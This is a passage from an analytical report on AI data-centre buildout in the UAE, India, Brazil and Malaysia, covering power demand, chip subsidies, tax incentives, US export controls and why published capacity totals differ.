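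The UAE uses about 173 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, an average of nearly 20 GW. Zanon estimates that the full campus could add a quarter to that. Running at 5 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year, it would use 43.8 TWh.

This treats 5 GW as facility power. If it is IT power, cooling and other losses come on top:

| Running at full load all year | If the figure is facility power | If it is IT power, at a PUE of 1.4 |
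|---|---|---|
| First 200 MW | 1.8 TWh (1% of national demand) | 2.5 TWh (1.4%) |
| Stargate UAE, 1 GW | 8.8 TWh (5%) | 12.3 TWh (7%) |
| Full campus, 5 GW | 43.8 TWh (25%) | 61.3 TWh (35%) |

Actual use would be lower, since data centres typically average 60–80% of their capacity. At that rate, a campus with 5 GW of facility power would use 26–35 TWh a year, or 15–20% of current national demand. But the power system still has to cover the peak, and data centres in the UAE will need the most cooling on summer afternoons, when everyone else also turns up the air conditioning.

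The existing power system can absorb the first phase but not the full campus, which Zanon says new solar and gas plants would supply. Solar power suits hot afternoons, but AI data centres also run at night, so they need batteries or gas-fired power as well.

Zanon argues in the UAE's favour that the state can plan all this together. This is somewhat persuasive, because Abu Dhabi's ruling family and its investment funds are involved in the developer, the financing and the diplomacy over chips, so they can time the construction of power stations to match that of data halls. In Malaysia, by contrast, the government has approved more projects than the power system could supply if they all ran at full load.

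The first phase does not yet prove that state planning is faster. If Khazna meets its latest target, it will have put 200 MW into operation about 19 months after the unveiling. DayOne, a private company, added an estimated 190 MW at Nusajaya in about 13 months to January 2026, though it must have started some of that construction earlier. The advantage of state planning should be clearer in the later stages, when a developer needs several gigawatts of new generation and not just a spare grid connection. If the UAE spreads those stages across the country, its planners will also have to decide where the new power lines go before Khazna can build much of the remaining 4 GW.

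## What is India building, and who will use it?

Under the IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government subsidises access to about 45,000 AI chips that private companies provide. Google, Reliance and Tata are planning campuses of a gigawatt or more, each of which could hold many times as much computing power as all the subsidised chips combined. None of these campuses appears to have opened by early December 2026.

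Companies in India can import advanced chips without the US licence that Malaysian and Saudi companies need. The war in the Gulf has also led customers to turn to India. Sunil Gupta, who runs the Indian data centre company Yotta, said inquiries had risen sharply since March, each for 200–500 MW, according to The Straits Times' *India’s data centre boom is straining its power grid*.

### The public chips

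The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,372 crore (about $1.2 billion) over five years, of which 44% is for computing. The mission mostly subsidises the use of chips owned by companies, which bid to provide them at a price per hour. The government then pays part of the user's bill. The providers include Yotta, Tata Communications and Jio Platforms, part of the conglomerate Reliance.

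Providers had offered more than 38,000 GPUs by December 2025 and more than 45,000 by June 2026, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. The head of the mission has said the total could reach 100,000 by the end of 2026. This looks unlikely because the latest bidding round is for only 10,000.

Some of these chips may not be running. The investment bank Avendus reported in May that providers had committed more than 38,000 chips, according to Goel's summary in *India's AI data centres may deploy up to 700,000 GPUs*. About 22,000 of them were allocated to AI work, but Avendus still expected their deployment "in the near term".

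Users pay an average of Rs 65 (about 70 US cents) per GPU-hour, roughly a third of the global average, according to Construction World's *India Data Centre Capacity Expands to 1500 MW*. The lowest bids averaged nearly Rs 115, so a 40% subsidy would bring the price to Rs 69, close to what users pay.

Start-ups, researchers, universities and government agencies can all apply to the IndiaAI Mission for subsidised computing time. Singh writes in *India's AI compute race* that the mission considers applicants' eligibility, the hours they want and the subsidy they need, and examines large requests more closely. Government bodies ran 78 of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, more than any other group in the breakdown in TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission*.

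By August the mission had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The average project therefore got about 39,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 54 GPUs for a month. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India told Singh that the government should concentrate its GPUs on a few deserving users, because scale matters so much for frontier models. The average suggests that it has mostly spread them across many projects instead.

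Companies building their own models need far more compute. The government has chosen 20 proposals for Indian foundation models, general-purpose models that others can adapt. In November it unveiled three finished ones: EKA-1, from the Bengaluru company Socket AI, and two smaller models from ZenteiQ, which trained them on Google's AI chips.

EKA-1's size gives a rough idea of how much computing a builder uses. Socket AI trained the model, which has 26 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), on 7.5 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter per token, so EKA-1 would have needed about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. On H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak, that would take about 820,000 GPU-hours, or 1,100 chips for a month. At Rs 65 an hour, it would cost about Rs 5.3 crore ($600,000). The real figure would be lower if the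 model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and higher if Socket AI had to repeat failed runs.

### Why so many of the chips are idle

The 9.3 million approved hours would run the first bidding round's 12,896 H100s for only about a month. The research firm Rhodium Group estimates that nearly 80% of the mission's GPUs are unused, according to Financial Express. Judging by the approved hours, use appears even lower, unless the model builders' allocations are counted separately.

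"There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official said in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The government therefore plans to encourage providers to rent chips to customers worldwide at commercial rates, so the public programme may also serve foreign companies.

In the latest bidding round, the government has also offered to buy five years of GPU time in advance and pass it on to users as they apply. This would protect providers from weak demand but could be expensive. Running 10,000 chips continuously for five years at Rs 115 per chip per hour would cost about Rs 5,000 crore, more than the mission's computing budget of Rs 4,563 crore. The government would then have to recover much of the cost from users, buy fewer hours or find more money.

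The mission has so far spent much less than planned. It spent Rs 19 crore in the year to March 2025, and the government cut its budget for the following year from Rs 2,000 crore to Rs 800 crore.

### Google at Visakhapatnam

In October 2025, Google announced a 1 GW campus near Visakhapatnam, a port in the south-eastern state of Andhra Pradesh. Construction began in April 2026, and Google plans to invest $15 billion in India by 2030. AdaniConneX and Airtel's Nxtra are leading construction of the buildings, and Google will install and run the AI systems, according to Jacob's *Google begins work on $15 bn AI hub in Vizag*.

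In August, a Google executive said the company hoped to finish the first phase in 24–30 months, so between August 2028 and February 2029, and the whole campus within five years (Business Standard's *Google eyes first phase of Vizag AI hub by 2028*). Andhra Pradesh's chief minister, N. Chandrababu Naidu, now gives the opening date as 15 August 2028, India's Independence Day (Aruna, 2026, *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028*), which is at the optimistic end of Google's range.

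Google expects the campus to speed up its services in India, where use of its AI tools is growing fastest. It is also laying undersea cables from Visakhapatnam towards Singapore, Australia, the Middle East and Europe, so it could serve customers well beyond India.

### Reliance at Jamnagar

Reliance aims to build 3 GW of data centre capacity at Jamnagar, on the coast of Gujarat, according to the news aggregator Multibagg AI. Its chairman, Mukesh Ambani, told shareholders in June 2026 that the first 120 MW would open by the end of the year. This part is meant mainly for Indian consumers, companies and government bodies, unlike Google's campus. Reliance appears to own the chips.

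Business Standard's *Reliance Intelligence bets big on AI with Jamnagar compute platform* reports that the site will start with GB300s equivalent to more than 75,000 H100s for inference (running finished models). Measured in 8-bit arithmetic, that would take about 30,000 GB300s and 66 MW of IT power. If Reliance is instead using Nvidia's 4-bit comparison, which counts each GB300 as more H100s, it needs only 10,000 chips and 22 MW. Either way, the first chips would leave much of the 120 MW unused.

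Ambani also said this capacity could grow to more than 200,000 H100-equivalents. If all 120 MW went to IT equipment, it could power GB300s equivalent to about 137,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic. His figure therefore depends on newer chips, 4-bit arithmetic or more power.

Reliance is also building a 168 MW data centre at Jamnagar for Meta, due by mid-2028. Meta will lease capacity there for its "global infrastructure", according to the companies' statement in Business Standard's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre*.

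### Tata and OpenAI

OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to become the first customer of HyperVault, the data centre business of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS). The agreement starts with 100 MW and could grow to 1 GW, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Becomes First Customer of TCS Data Centre Business*. In September, HyperVault secured 264 acres in Hyderabad for a campus of up to 1 GW, which it will build in stages as customers sign up (The Pioneer's *TCS’s HyperVault to build Rs 70,000 Cr AI data centre in Hyderabad* (2026)).

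OpenAI's 100 MW may or may not be in Hyderabad. If it is, OpenAI's possible gigawatt and the Hyderabad gigawatt could be the same capacity, and adding them would count it twice. In October, a TCS executive said only that HyperVault was making progress, according to Business Standard's *No impact of Tata Sons board tussle on TCS*.

HyperVault's tenants will probably bring their own chips. TCS had planned to spend up to $7 billion on 1 GW, according to Telegraph India's *Tata Group, TCS partner OpenAI to build 100MW AI data centres*. That is less than a quarter of Stargate UAE's cost per megawatt, and would pay for buildings and cooling but not for racks of Nvidia GPUs.

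### How the two programmes compare

At about 680 H100s per megawatt, as in the older AI buildings at DayOne Nusajaya, 45,000 chips need about 66 MW of IT power. At a PUE of 1.4, facility power would be 93 MW. The pool also includes AMD, Intel and Google chips, so both figures are approximate.

| Project | Capacity | Stage in late 2026 | Likely chip owner | Expected users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission, several cities | About 66 MW (IT power) | Partly operational | Private providers | Indian start-ups, researchers and public bodies; perhaps foreign companies |
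| Google, Visakhapatnam | 1 GW | First phase under construction, the rest planned | Google | Google and its cloud customers in India and abroad |
| Reliance, Jamnagar | 120 MW | Under construction | Reliance | Indian consumers, companies and public bodies |
| Reliance for Meta, Jamnagar | 168 MW | Planned, due by mid-2028 | Meta | Meta's services worldwide |
| HyperVault, Hyderabad | Up to 1 GW | Planned | Tenants | AI companies and hyperscalers |

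The whole public pool would use about a fifteenth of the power capacity of Google's campus if the 1 GW is IT power. The gap in computing power would be larger if the campus were filled with GB300s, which would provide about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25 times as much as the public chips.

The two programmes overlap somewhat. Jio Platforms provides chips to the mission, and Construction World lists Jamnagar among the places where the mission's providers have data centres. The government has also ordered an AI system of its own, rated at 1.1 exaflops (1.1 quintillion operations per second). That equals only 560 H100s if the figure refers to 8-bit arithmetic, or 1,100 if 16-bit.

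### Tax breaks, land and data rules

India's 2026 budget gave foreign cloud companies what Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* calls an "exceptionally generous" 20-year tax holiday. A foreign company that runs servers in a country can be taxed there on profits from customers elsewhere. The holiday reduces that risk, so it is most useful to companies that serve customers in other countries from India. An Indian cloud company competing for the same customers would presumably not qualify.

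State governments add their own concessions on land, electricity and duties. Andhra Pradesh allotted 601 acres for Google's project. Foreign investors can own 100% of an Indian data centre without prior government approval, under the "automatic route" described in KPMG's *India's Data Centre Revolution* (2026). India has classed data centres as infrastructure since 2022, which generally makes long-term borrowing easier.

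Data localisation rules, which require companies to keep certain data in the country, create demand for Indian data centres. EnterpriseAM lists these rules, along with 5G and AI, among the reasons India's installed capacity grew from 590 MW in 2019 to 1.4 GW in early 2026. OpenAI and Tata also cite data residency, especially for government work, as a reason to build in India.

But storing data takes much less computing than training a model on it, so localisation helps ordinary data centres more than AI campuses. It also doesn't require Indian ownership, so a foreign company can keep Indian data on its own chips in a rented building in Hyderabad. Rhodium Group says the rules partly aim to raise domestic demand, and thinks they could cause friction with the United States.

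### Power and water at Visakhapatnam

A large investor can get approval quickly, as Google did for its campus. A Google executive told Mint (*Inside Google's Vizag data centre*) that India's single-window system let the company apply for land, power and other clearances at the same time. Rhodium Group says a typical data centre project in India needs 30–40 separate approvals, so smaller developers may find the process harder.

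Electricity will probably be harder to secure than permits. Deloitte estimates that data centres could add 2–3 GW to Andhra Pradesh's peak demand by 2030, according to Financial Express' *India’s data centre power demand to jump 6x by 2030*. Google's campus, once completed, could use between a third and 60% of that, depending on whether its 1 GW includes cooling. Deloitte warns that transmission lines take much longer to build than solar and wind farms.

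India's solar plants can already produce more electricity at times than the grid can carry. India lost over 8,100 gigawatt-hours of solar generation this way in the second quarter of 2026, according to Rhodium Group. Averaged over the quarter, that is 3.7 GW, enough for about three campuses like Google's. Google will still need storage or other power stations at night.

Google plans to cool the campus with air and says it will use about as much water as an office of the same size. This should reduce the strain on local water supplies, but air cooling usually takes more electricity than evaporative cooling, especially in a hot climate. *Power, water, jobs* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that residents remain worried about the environment. In August the state's high court refused to halt construction but ordered the government to produce the project's paperwork, and that order could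 still slow the project.

### Whom do the foreign campuses serve?

Indian politicians argue that having the machines in the country is valuable in itself. Telangana's chief minister, A. Revanth Reddy, says computing power is becoming public infrastructure and having it in his state "gives us an advantage". Supporters also expect faster AI services, better tools for Indian languages and new technology companies around the campuses.

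Rhodium Group is more sceptical, arguing that India is building computing capacity faster than it can use it, so the new data centres will mainly help global cloud companies expand. Hyperscalers lease roughly 60% of India's data centre capacity, while data centres used only by Indian organisations account for less than 13%, according to Rhodium's figures in Financial Express. Few Indian start-ups train their own models, and India's large IT companies prefer global clouds because they have to meet the rules of many countries.

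These figures are good evidence that foreign companies control most of the capacity, but weaker evidence of who benefits from it. When someone in Chennai asks Google's Gemini a question, a foreign company's chips serve an Indian user. OpenAI counts more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in India, so there is plenty of such demand. Rhodium Group says most Indian companies' computing currently goes abroad through global clouds, and some of it could move to Visakhapatnam once Google opens there. The criticism fits Meta's data centre at Jamnagar better, because Meta has said the site will serve its global operations.

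Jobs are a weaker part of the government's case. Rhodium Group says states have offered incentives in return for employment that data centres cannot provide, and expects pressure to revise the terms as this becomes obvious. It considers the national tax holiday safer from revision. A developer that has only secured land, as HyperVault has in Hyderabad, is therefore more exposed to a change in state policy than Google, which is already building.

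Rhodium Group also forecast in October that Chinese AI companies would rent India's spare chips as long as US rules allowed it. The November 2026 rule has since limited their opportunity to do so. Its threshold equals less than 2% of the public pool.

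## What is Brazil building, and who will use it?

The best-known AI data centre under construction in Brazil is for ByteDance's video app TikTok. Two other campuses, in Rio de Janeiro and Rio Grande do Sul, have much larger announced capacities, but nearly all of that capacity is still only planned. A tax law signed in September 2026 is meant to attract more developers, but companies could not yet use it in mid-November because the government was still writing the detailed rules. Brazilian companies now need a US licence to import advanced chips.

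### TikTok's site at Pecém

The TikTok site is in the Pecém port complex in Ceará, a north-eastern state. In 2025 ByteDance was discussing a 300 MW data centre there with Casa dos Ventos, a Brazilian renewable energy company, and the project could later triple in size, according to Silicon UK's *Huawei, ByteDance 'Plan' Major Brazil Cloud Deals*. TikTok confirmed the project that December, with the Brazilian company Omnia developing the data centre and about 200 MW of IT power in the first phase. At a PUE of 1.4, 200 MW of IT power requires 280 MW of facility power, which is close to 300 MW, so both figures could describe the same phase. The site was still under construction in November 2026, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA para chips* (2026).

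Cid Gomes, the senator who steered the tax law through the Senate, put the total investment at R$230 billion (roughly US$40 billion) over four stages, according to Tribuna do Paraná's *Senado aprova incentivos fiscais para atrair data centers ao Brasil*. A 900 MW campus would cost about US$6 billion at the price per megawatt that Tata Consultancy Services planned in India, which probably excluded chips. Most of the R$230 billion must therefore be for servers, perhaps including replacements over many years, or for more capacity than ByteDance was discussing in 2025.

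TikTok will presumably own those servers, but it is unclear which chips they will contain. Unless BIS grants ByteDance a licence for advanced Nvidia chips, the company will have to use ordinary processors, less powerful AI chips or Chinese ones. Until November, it could also have rented Nvidia chips from another company at Pecém, as it did in Malaysia.

The November 2026 rule restricts that option through the import licence and the limit on remote access. The exception for recommender systems could cover TikTok's video rankings, but Exame describes it as applying only to the limit on remote access, so a Brazilian cloud company would still need the import licence.

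Most of the site's users will probably be abroad. It is in an export processing zone, which gives companies tax breaks for selling to other countries.

### Rio AI City and Scala's campus

Rio AI City is a project of the Brazilian operator Elea near Rio de Janeiro's Olympic Park. Elea and the city announced it in 2025 and projected at least 1.5 GW by 2027 and about 3 GW by 2032. Scala Data Centers announced a larger campus in 2024, at Eldorado do Sul in the southern state of Rio Grande do Sul. It could eventually reach 4.75 GW, but the first stage was only 54 MW.

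The two headline figures total almost 8 GW, about 40 times the first phase at Pecém. They show how much power and land the developers hope to secure, but are a poor guide to what customers have ordered. The 2027 target in Rio looks especially unlikely, since even DayOne added only about 190 MW in 13 months at its main Johor campus.

| Project | Capacity | Stage in late 2026 | Likely chip owner | Expected users |
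|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, Pecém, first phase | About 200 MW (IT power) | Under construction | TikTok | TikTok's services, mostly abroad |
| TikTok, Pecém, later phases | Perhaps 600 MW | Planned | TikTok | As above |
| Rio AI City | About 3 GW | Mostly planned | Tenants | Cloud and AI companies |
| Scala, Eldorado do Sul | Up to 4.75 GW | Mostly planned | Tenants | Cloud and AI companies |

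Elea and Scala mainly offer colocation, so their tenants would usually bring the chips. The November 2026 rule therefore favours American tenants, who don't need a licence.

### What Redata offers and asks in return

The Brazilian government created Redata, a special tax scheme for data centres, in September 2025. It used a provisional measure, a decree that takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress approves it in time. The measure lapsed in February 2026. Congress then passed a replacement bill, which the Senate approved on 1 September, according to Agência Brasil's *Senado aprova projeto que cria incentivos para data centers no Brasil* (2026). The president's office signed it on 15 September.

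The new law suspends import duty, the federal tax on industrial products, and PIS and Cofins, two federal levies on revenue that also apply to imports (Senado Federal's *Sancionada lei de incentivo para a instalação de data centers* (2026)). Tribuna do Paraná reports that the law also removes taxes on exported data centre services. Both operators and equipment suppliers can benefit.

In return, a company has to meet four main conditions:

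- It must cover its electricity demand from clean or renewable sources, through contracts or its own power plants.
- It may use no more than 0.05 litres of water per kilowatt-hour to cool its equipment, measured over a year.
- It must reserve at least 10% of its capacity for the Brazilian market.
- It must invest 2% of the value of the equipment it buys with the tax break in Brazilian research and innovation for the digital industry.

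A company that bought $1 billion of servers under the scheme would owe $20 million for research. At a site the size of Pecém's first phase, the 10% condition would reserve about 20 MW of IT power for "the Brazilian market", but its value is harder to estimate because that phrase could mean a university training a model or a foreign app serving Brazilian viewers. Neither the percentage nor the tax break guarantees Brazilian companies a low price. Civil society groups quoted by Agência Brasil argue that digital sovereignty requires more than having servers in Brazil, and that Congress did not debate the bill enough.

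The law is in force, but companies can't yet benefit from it. Agência Brasil's *Sancionado regime especial para incentivar instalação de datacenters* (2026) explains that the government still has to decide how companies qualify and which technical criteria they must meet. Exame reported on 19 November that the government was still preparing the rules. The tax authority's estimate that Redata would cost R$5.2 billion (about US$1 billion) in 2026 therefore looks too high. The authority expects the cost to fall to R$1 billion a year in 2027 and 2028, because a wider tax reform will replace some of the taxes.

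The Senate also changed the wording on imports and energy sources at the last minute. It treated these as drafting changes, so the bill did not have to return to the lower house. The Senate's president said some in the lower house might consider one of the changes substantive, as Queiroz (2026) reports in *Redata vai à sanção com mudanças que abrem disputas sobre importações*. The government's rules may have to settle what the Senate left unclear.

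TikTok may not need Redata, because the export zone at Pecém already offers tax relief. The scheme matters more to developers elsewhere, such as Elea and Scala, and to the companies that would install chips in their data centres.

### The public supercomputer

In 2024 the Brazilian government presented a national AI plan with about R$23 billion of planned spending by 2028. Unlike Redata, the plan would pay for computing power that the state controls. One aim is to have a supercomputer among the five most powerful in the world.

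The National Laboratory for Scientific Computing (LNCC) is in charge of the supercomputer project. The project involves about R$1 billion (just under US$200 million) and may need thousands of AI chips, according to Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*. The whole sum would buy roughly 6,500 H100-equivalents at $28,000 each, the price implied by ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia. Recent chips providing that much compute would need about 5 MW of IT power. The laboratory would get less compute than this because it also has to pay for the building, electricity and staff.

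Brazilian researchers could train mid-sized models on such a machine without renting from a foreign cloud. But it would be small by commercial standards. The 10% domestic share of a single 200 MW site would have about four times as much power. The budget also seems unlikely to buy one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers.

The November 2026 rule adds another obstacle. Queiroz points out that its licence requirement applies equally to private buyers and Brazilian public institutions. Depending on the chips it selects, the government may need US permission to equip its own laboratory. The UAE's government agencies, by contrast, are on a US list of approved recipients.

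### Renewable power, the grid and water

Brazil's main attraction for data centre developers is its electricity, nearly 90% of which comes from renewable sources, mostly hydropower. The north-east has so much wind and solar power that the grid operator often orders plants to cut their output, partly because there are too few lines to carry the electricity to the big cities in the south. A data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará could use some of that electricity where it is produced.

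A region with spare generation can still lack a secure grid connection for a new 300 MW customer. The grid operator first refused to connect the Pecém project because it could destabilise the network, then approved it later in 2025. Rio AI City and Scala's campus would each need at least about ten times as much power, so they will probably depend on new transmission lines as well as new power plants.

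Redata's clean power condition doesn't solve this problem. A developer can meet it by signing a contract with a solar farm, but the grid still has to supply the site from other plants at night. If many data centres open before Brazil adds storage, gas-fired plants may cover part of the demand.

The water condition is much stricter. A data centre with 100 MW of IT power uses 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day at full load, so it could use no more than about 120,000 litres of water a day if the limit applies to the electricity used by the IT equipment. AMRO's estimate for Johor, 4.2 million litres, is 35 times as much. Redata therefore practically rules out cooling that evaporates large amounts of water, and developers would have to use closed loops or air cooling.

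Water is a sensitive subject near Pecém, where droughts are common. TikTok's partners say their closed-loop system will need little water. The Anacé, an indigenous people who live nearby, still oppose the project and say the authorities approved it without properly consulting them, a complaint that low water use would not resolve. International Labour Organization Convention 169, which Brazil has ratified, requires governments to consult indigenous peoples on measures that may affect them directly.

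### Why did Washington list Brazil?

Of the five countries that now need licences, Brazil is the only one outside Southeast Asia. According to Queiroz, BIS cites a risk of diversion in all five but names no Brazilian company involved and gives no evidence of a specific case in Brazil. Queiroz calls the listing preventive. The smuggling allegations that preceded the rule concerned Southeast Asia and Taiwan.

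According to Exame, the US government's two reasons are the rapid growth of Brazil's data centre industry and the presence of cloud services run by Huawei, a Chinese technology company under US sanctions. In 2025 Huawei was reportedly planning to use data centres belonging to Dataprev, the state company that manages Brazil's social security data. Huawei was also in talks with the cloud company Edge UOL.

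Neither reason is strong evidence of diversion. India's data centre industry is also growing fast, but India isn't on the list. Huawei's presence shows that Chinese companies do business in Brazil, but Huawei makes its own AI chips, and a Huawei cloud service doesn't show that anyone has passed Nvidia chips to China.

The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) says the rule gives no reason for including Brazil, and considers the Pecém site the most likely one. This is plausible because Brazil's clearest similarity to Malaysia is a large Chinese tenant. But that would be a reason to worry about remote access, which the rule already controls separately. Requiring a licence for every non-American buyer in the country goes much further.

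Igor Lucena, an economist at the Fundação Getulio Vargas, told the newspaper Gazeta do Povo that the listing reflects American displeasure with Brazil's regulation of big technology companies and with President Lula's criticism of Washington, according to Tribuna do Paraná's *EUA impõem restrições à venda de chips avançados para o Brasil*. Relations were tense, and Galão (2026), in *Governo Trump impõe restrições tecnológicas e comerciais ao Brasil*, places the chip rule alongside US pressure on Brazilian farm exports. But this evidence is circumstantial, and Singapore is also on the list without having such a quarrel with Washington.

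Lucena also expects Brazil to be limited to AI of low or medium complexity if it can't get the chips. This seems too pessimistic as long as BIS can still approve licences and American cloud companies can bring in chips and rent them to Brazilians.

### How Brazil responded

The Brazilian government stressed that the rule required authorisation and was "not a prohibition", and said it could not yet judge the effect on imports. It set up a task force under Márcio Elias Rosa, the minister for industry and trade, and Esther Dweck, the minister for public management. Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips* reports that there was little alarm inside the government, though officials did not rule out negotiating or contesting the rule. They recognised that control over the supply of these chips gives the US considerable leverage.

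ABES, an association of about 2,000 Brazilian software and technology companies, was more worried. It said the rule could raise costs, discourage investment in data centres, put Brazilian companies at a disadvantage against American subsidiaries, and affect universities and research centres. ABES wants Brazil to negotiate a steady supply of chips in exchange for cooperation on export controls. That approach fits the criteria BIS uses to review applications.

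Negotiators could also point to the terms other countries get. Licence applications for Brazil are judged case by case, but those for Saudi Arabia and the UAE start with a presumption of approval, according to A&O Shearman. Under these rules, a Saudi company has a better chance of getting a licence than a Brazilian one, although BIS has restricted chips for Saudi Arabia for much longer.

Brazil also risks tighter US restrictions if it does nothing to stop evasion of chip export controls. Correio Braziliense's *EUA impõem restrições à exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026) reports that if a country tolerates evasion, Washington could downgrade its status in the export control system or restrict its access to other kinds of chips.

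Neither ABES nor the government has estimated how much investment is at risk. Exame expects the amount to depend on how fast BIS handles applications. For now, American cloud companies are the safest source of new AI chips in Brazil. But Donald Trump has talked about restricting the data centres they run abroad, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), although it is unclear whether this will become policy.

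## Why do totals for the same market differ so widely?

Figures published in 2026 for data centre capacity in Malaysia range from about 1,400 MW to 23,500 MW. Both come from government ministers, and both could be right. The lower figure is the power that data centres were drawing in August. The higher figure is what 117 approved projects could draw if developers finished them all and ran them at full load.

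The property consultancies Cushman & Wakefield, JLL and Knight Frank have published totals for Johor. *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction* (Yaacob, 2026) gives Cushman & Wakefield's figures, *Malaysia's data centre capacity to double to 2,055MW by 2026* (Ong, 2026) gives JLL's, and *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (TechRepublic, 2026) gives Knight Frank's. The national counts come from the trade ministry, the energy minister, the investment bank Kenanga and Tenaga Nasional (TNB), Peninsular Malaysia's electricity utility.

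| Area | Counted by | Date | What the figure covers | Capacity and stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johor | Cushman & Wakefield | Mid-2026 | IT power | 1,110 MW operational, 602 MW under construction, 2,486 MW planned |
| Johor | JLL | April 2026 | Kind of power not specified | 850 MW operational, 1,800 MW under construction, 2,700 MW "pipeline" |
| Johor | Knight Frank | August 2026 | IT power | 1,110 MW operational, 8,542 MW pipeline |
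| Malaysia | Trade ministry | November 2026 | Maximum demand of 117 approved projects | 23,500 MW, all stages |
| Malaysia | Kenanga | August 2026 | Projects with a secured electricity supply | 12,300 MW, stages not separated |
| Peninsular Malaysia | TNB | March 2026 | Maximum demand in supply contracts | 4,500 MW operational, 3,800 MW under construction |
| Malaysia | Energy minister | August 2026 | Demand of operational sites | 2,346 MW contracted, 1,374 MW drawn |

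### The three counts of Johor

The totals for operational capacity differ mostly because they were measured at different dates. Developers opened 212 MW in Johor in the first half of 2026. Subtracting that from Cushman & Wakefield's total gives about 900 MW for the end of 2025, close to JLL's 850 MW in April.

The two firms differ more on capacity under construction. JLL counts 1,800 MW in Johor, three times Cushman & Wakefield's figure and well above the 1,039 MW that Cushman & Wakefield counts in all of Malaysia. Cushman & Wakefield includes a project only once work has begun on the site and an opening date has been announced. JLL may count every phase of a campus as soon as work starts on the first.

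JLL's "pipeline" is also ambiguous. Johor's total is 5,350 MW if the 2,700 MW is in addition to the 1,800 MW, but 3,550 MW if it includes the 1,800 MW. The lower total is more likely. JLL expects Malaysia to reach 5,555 MW in all, with 2,055 MW operational by the end of 2026 and another 3,500 MW later. A Johor total of 5,350 MW would leave only about 200 MW for the rest of the country, where Cushman & Wakefield already counts 437 MW under construction. The lower total is about 15% below Cushman & Wakefield's total for Johor.

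Knight Frank and Cushman & Wakefield report the same operational capacity, to the megawatt, and the same colocation vacancy rate of 0.7%. Separate counts would rarely match so closely, so the firms may share a source, and their agreement is weak evidence that the figures are correct.

Knight Frank's pipeline total is almost three times Cushman & Wakefield's 3,088 MW. Cushman & Wakefield counts planned capacity only if an operator has committed to and announced it. Knight Frank presumably starts counting earlier, perhaps when a developer buys land. YTL Power had 150 MW operational in mid-2026 and was due to complete another 200 MW by June 2027, according to Business Today's *Malaysia’s Energy Sector Receive Fresh Boost From DC Growth* (2026). The company has also bought land for a further 1 GW, so its total could be 150, 350 or 1,350 MW, depending on the cut-off.

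### What else the totals include

Consultancies usually count IT power, but an electricity contract has to cover the whole facility. Princeton Digital's campus in Sedenak has 150 MW according to *Malaysia aspires to provide the backbone of the global AI boom* (Chandler, 2025) and 190 MW according to Newswav's *TNB targets 5,000 MW capacity by 2035 for Malaysia’s data centre boom*. A PUE of 1.27 would explain the gap, although neither article specifies whether its figure is for IT power or the whole facility. At a PUE of 1.4, Cushman & Wakefield's total for Johor rises from 4,198 MW to almost 5,900 MW, which is still far below the trade ministry's 23,500 MW.

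Some totals cover only colocation sites and leave out those that companies such as Microsoft build for themselves. Cushman & Wakefield's map of Johor and Knight Frank's global forecast, *Data Centres* (2026), include both kinds.

Leased capacity is normally smaller than installed capacity because some space stands empty, but it can be larger because tenants also sign for buildings that don't exist yet. DayOne's bookings across all its markets come to 2.3 GW, according to The Straits Times, more than twice the 962 MW it had in operation in September 2026.

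Contracts also tend to describe a site's final size. *TM Secures 280 MW Power Supply For Johor Data Centre* (Chee, 2026) reports that TM Nxera, a joint venture of Malaysian and Singaporean telecoms companies, secured 280 MW for a Johor data centre of which only the first phase was due to open in 2026.

Two official figures for contracted power are far apart. TNB's contracts with 36 operational data centres allow for about 4.5 GW, according to Bernama's *TNB Supplies Power To 36 Data Centres Through 1Q 2026* (2026), but the energy minister, Fadillah Yusof, told Parliament that contracted demand was 2,346 MW in August, Malaysiakini reports. His figure is presumably the sum of the demand that operators must also declare each year, which would probably explain the gap.

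### When does a plan count?

The largest differences come from the point at which a plan enters the total. Figures from 2024 illustrate this well, because they are close enough in time that growth cannot explain the gaps:

- By December, developers had applied for more than 11,000 MW of electricity, according to AMRO.
- They had signed supply contracts for 5,900 MW, according to Fulcrum's *Data Centres Energy Demand and Sustainability* (2025).
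- Operational data centres had 505 MW of IT power, by Knight Frank's count.
- Data centres were drawing 405 MW.

A headline figure for Malaysia's capacity may include data centres that haven't been built. Chandler's article says that capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor had passed 1,500 MW in 2024, citing the market research firm DC Byte. Knight Frank counted 397 MW of operational IT power there, so DC Byte's figure probably included unbuilt projects.

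At the equivalent stages in 2026, 23.5 GW had government approval, 12.3 GW had a secured electricity supply, and 8.3 GW was covered by TNB's contracts with sites that were operational or under construction.

The figures for operational capacity and actual use are reasonably consistent. If Johor still has about 80% of national capacity, as in 2024, its 1,110 MW implies that Malaysia has nearly 1,400 MW of operational IT power, or about 1,900 MW of facility power at a PUE of 1.4. Data centres drew 1,374 MW in August, about 70% of this facility power and within the usual range of 60–80%. *Data Centre Electricity Demand In Malaysia Projected To Surge To 31%* reports annual consumption of 10,544 GWh, which is a similar average draw of 1.2 GW.

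### Why developers reserve power they don't use

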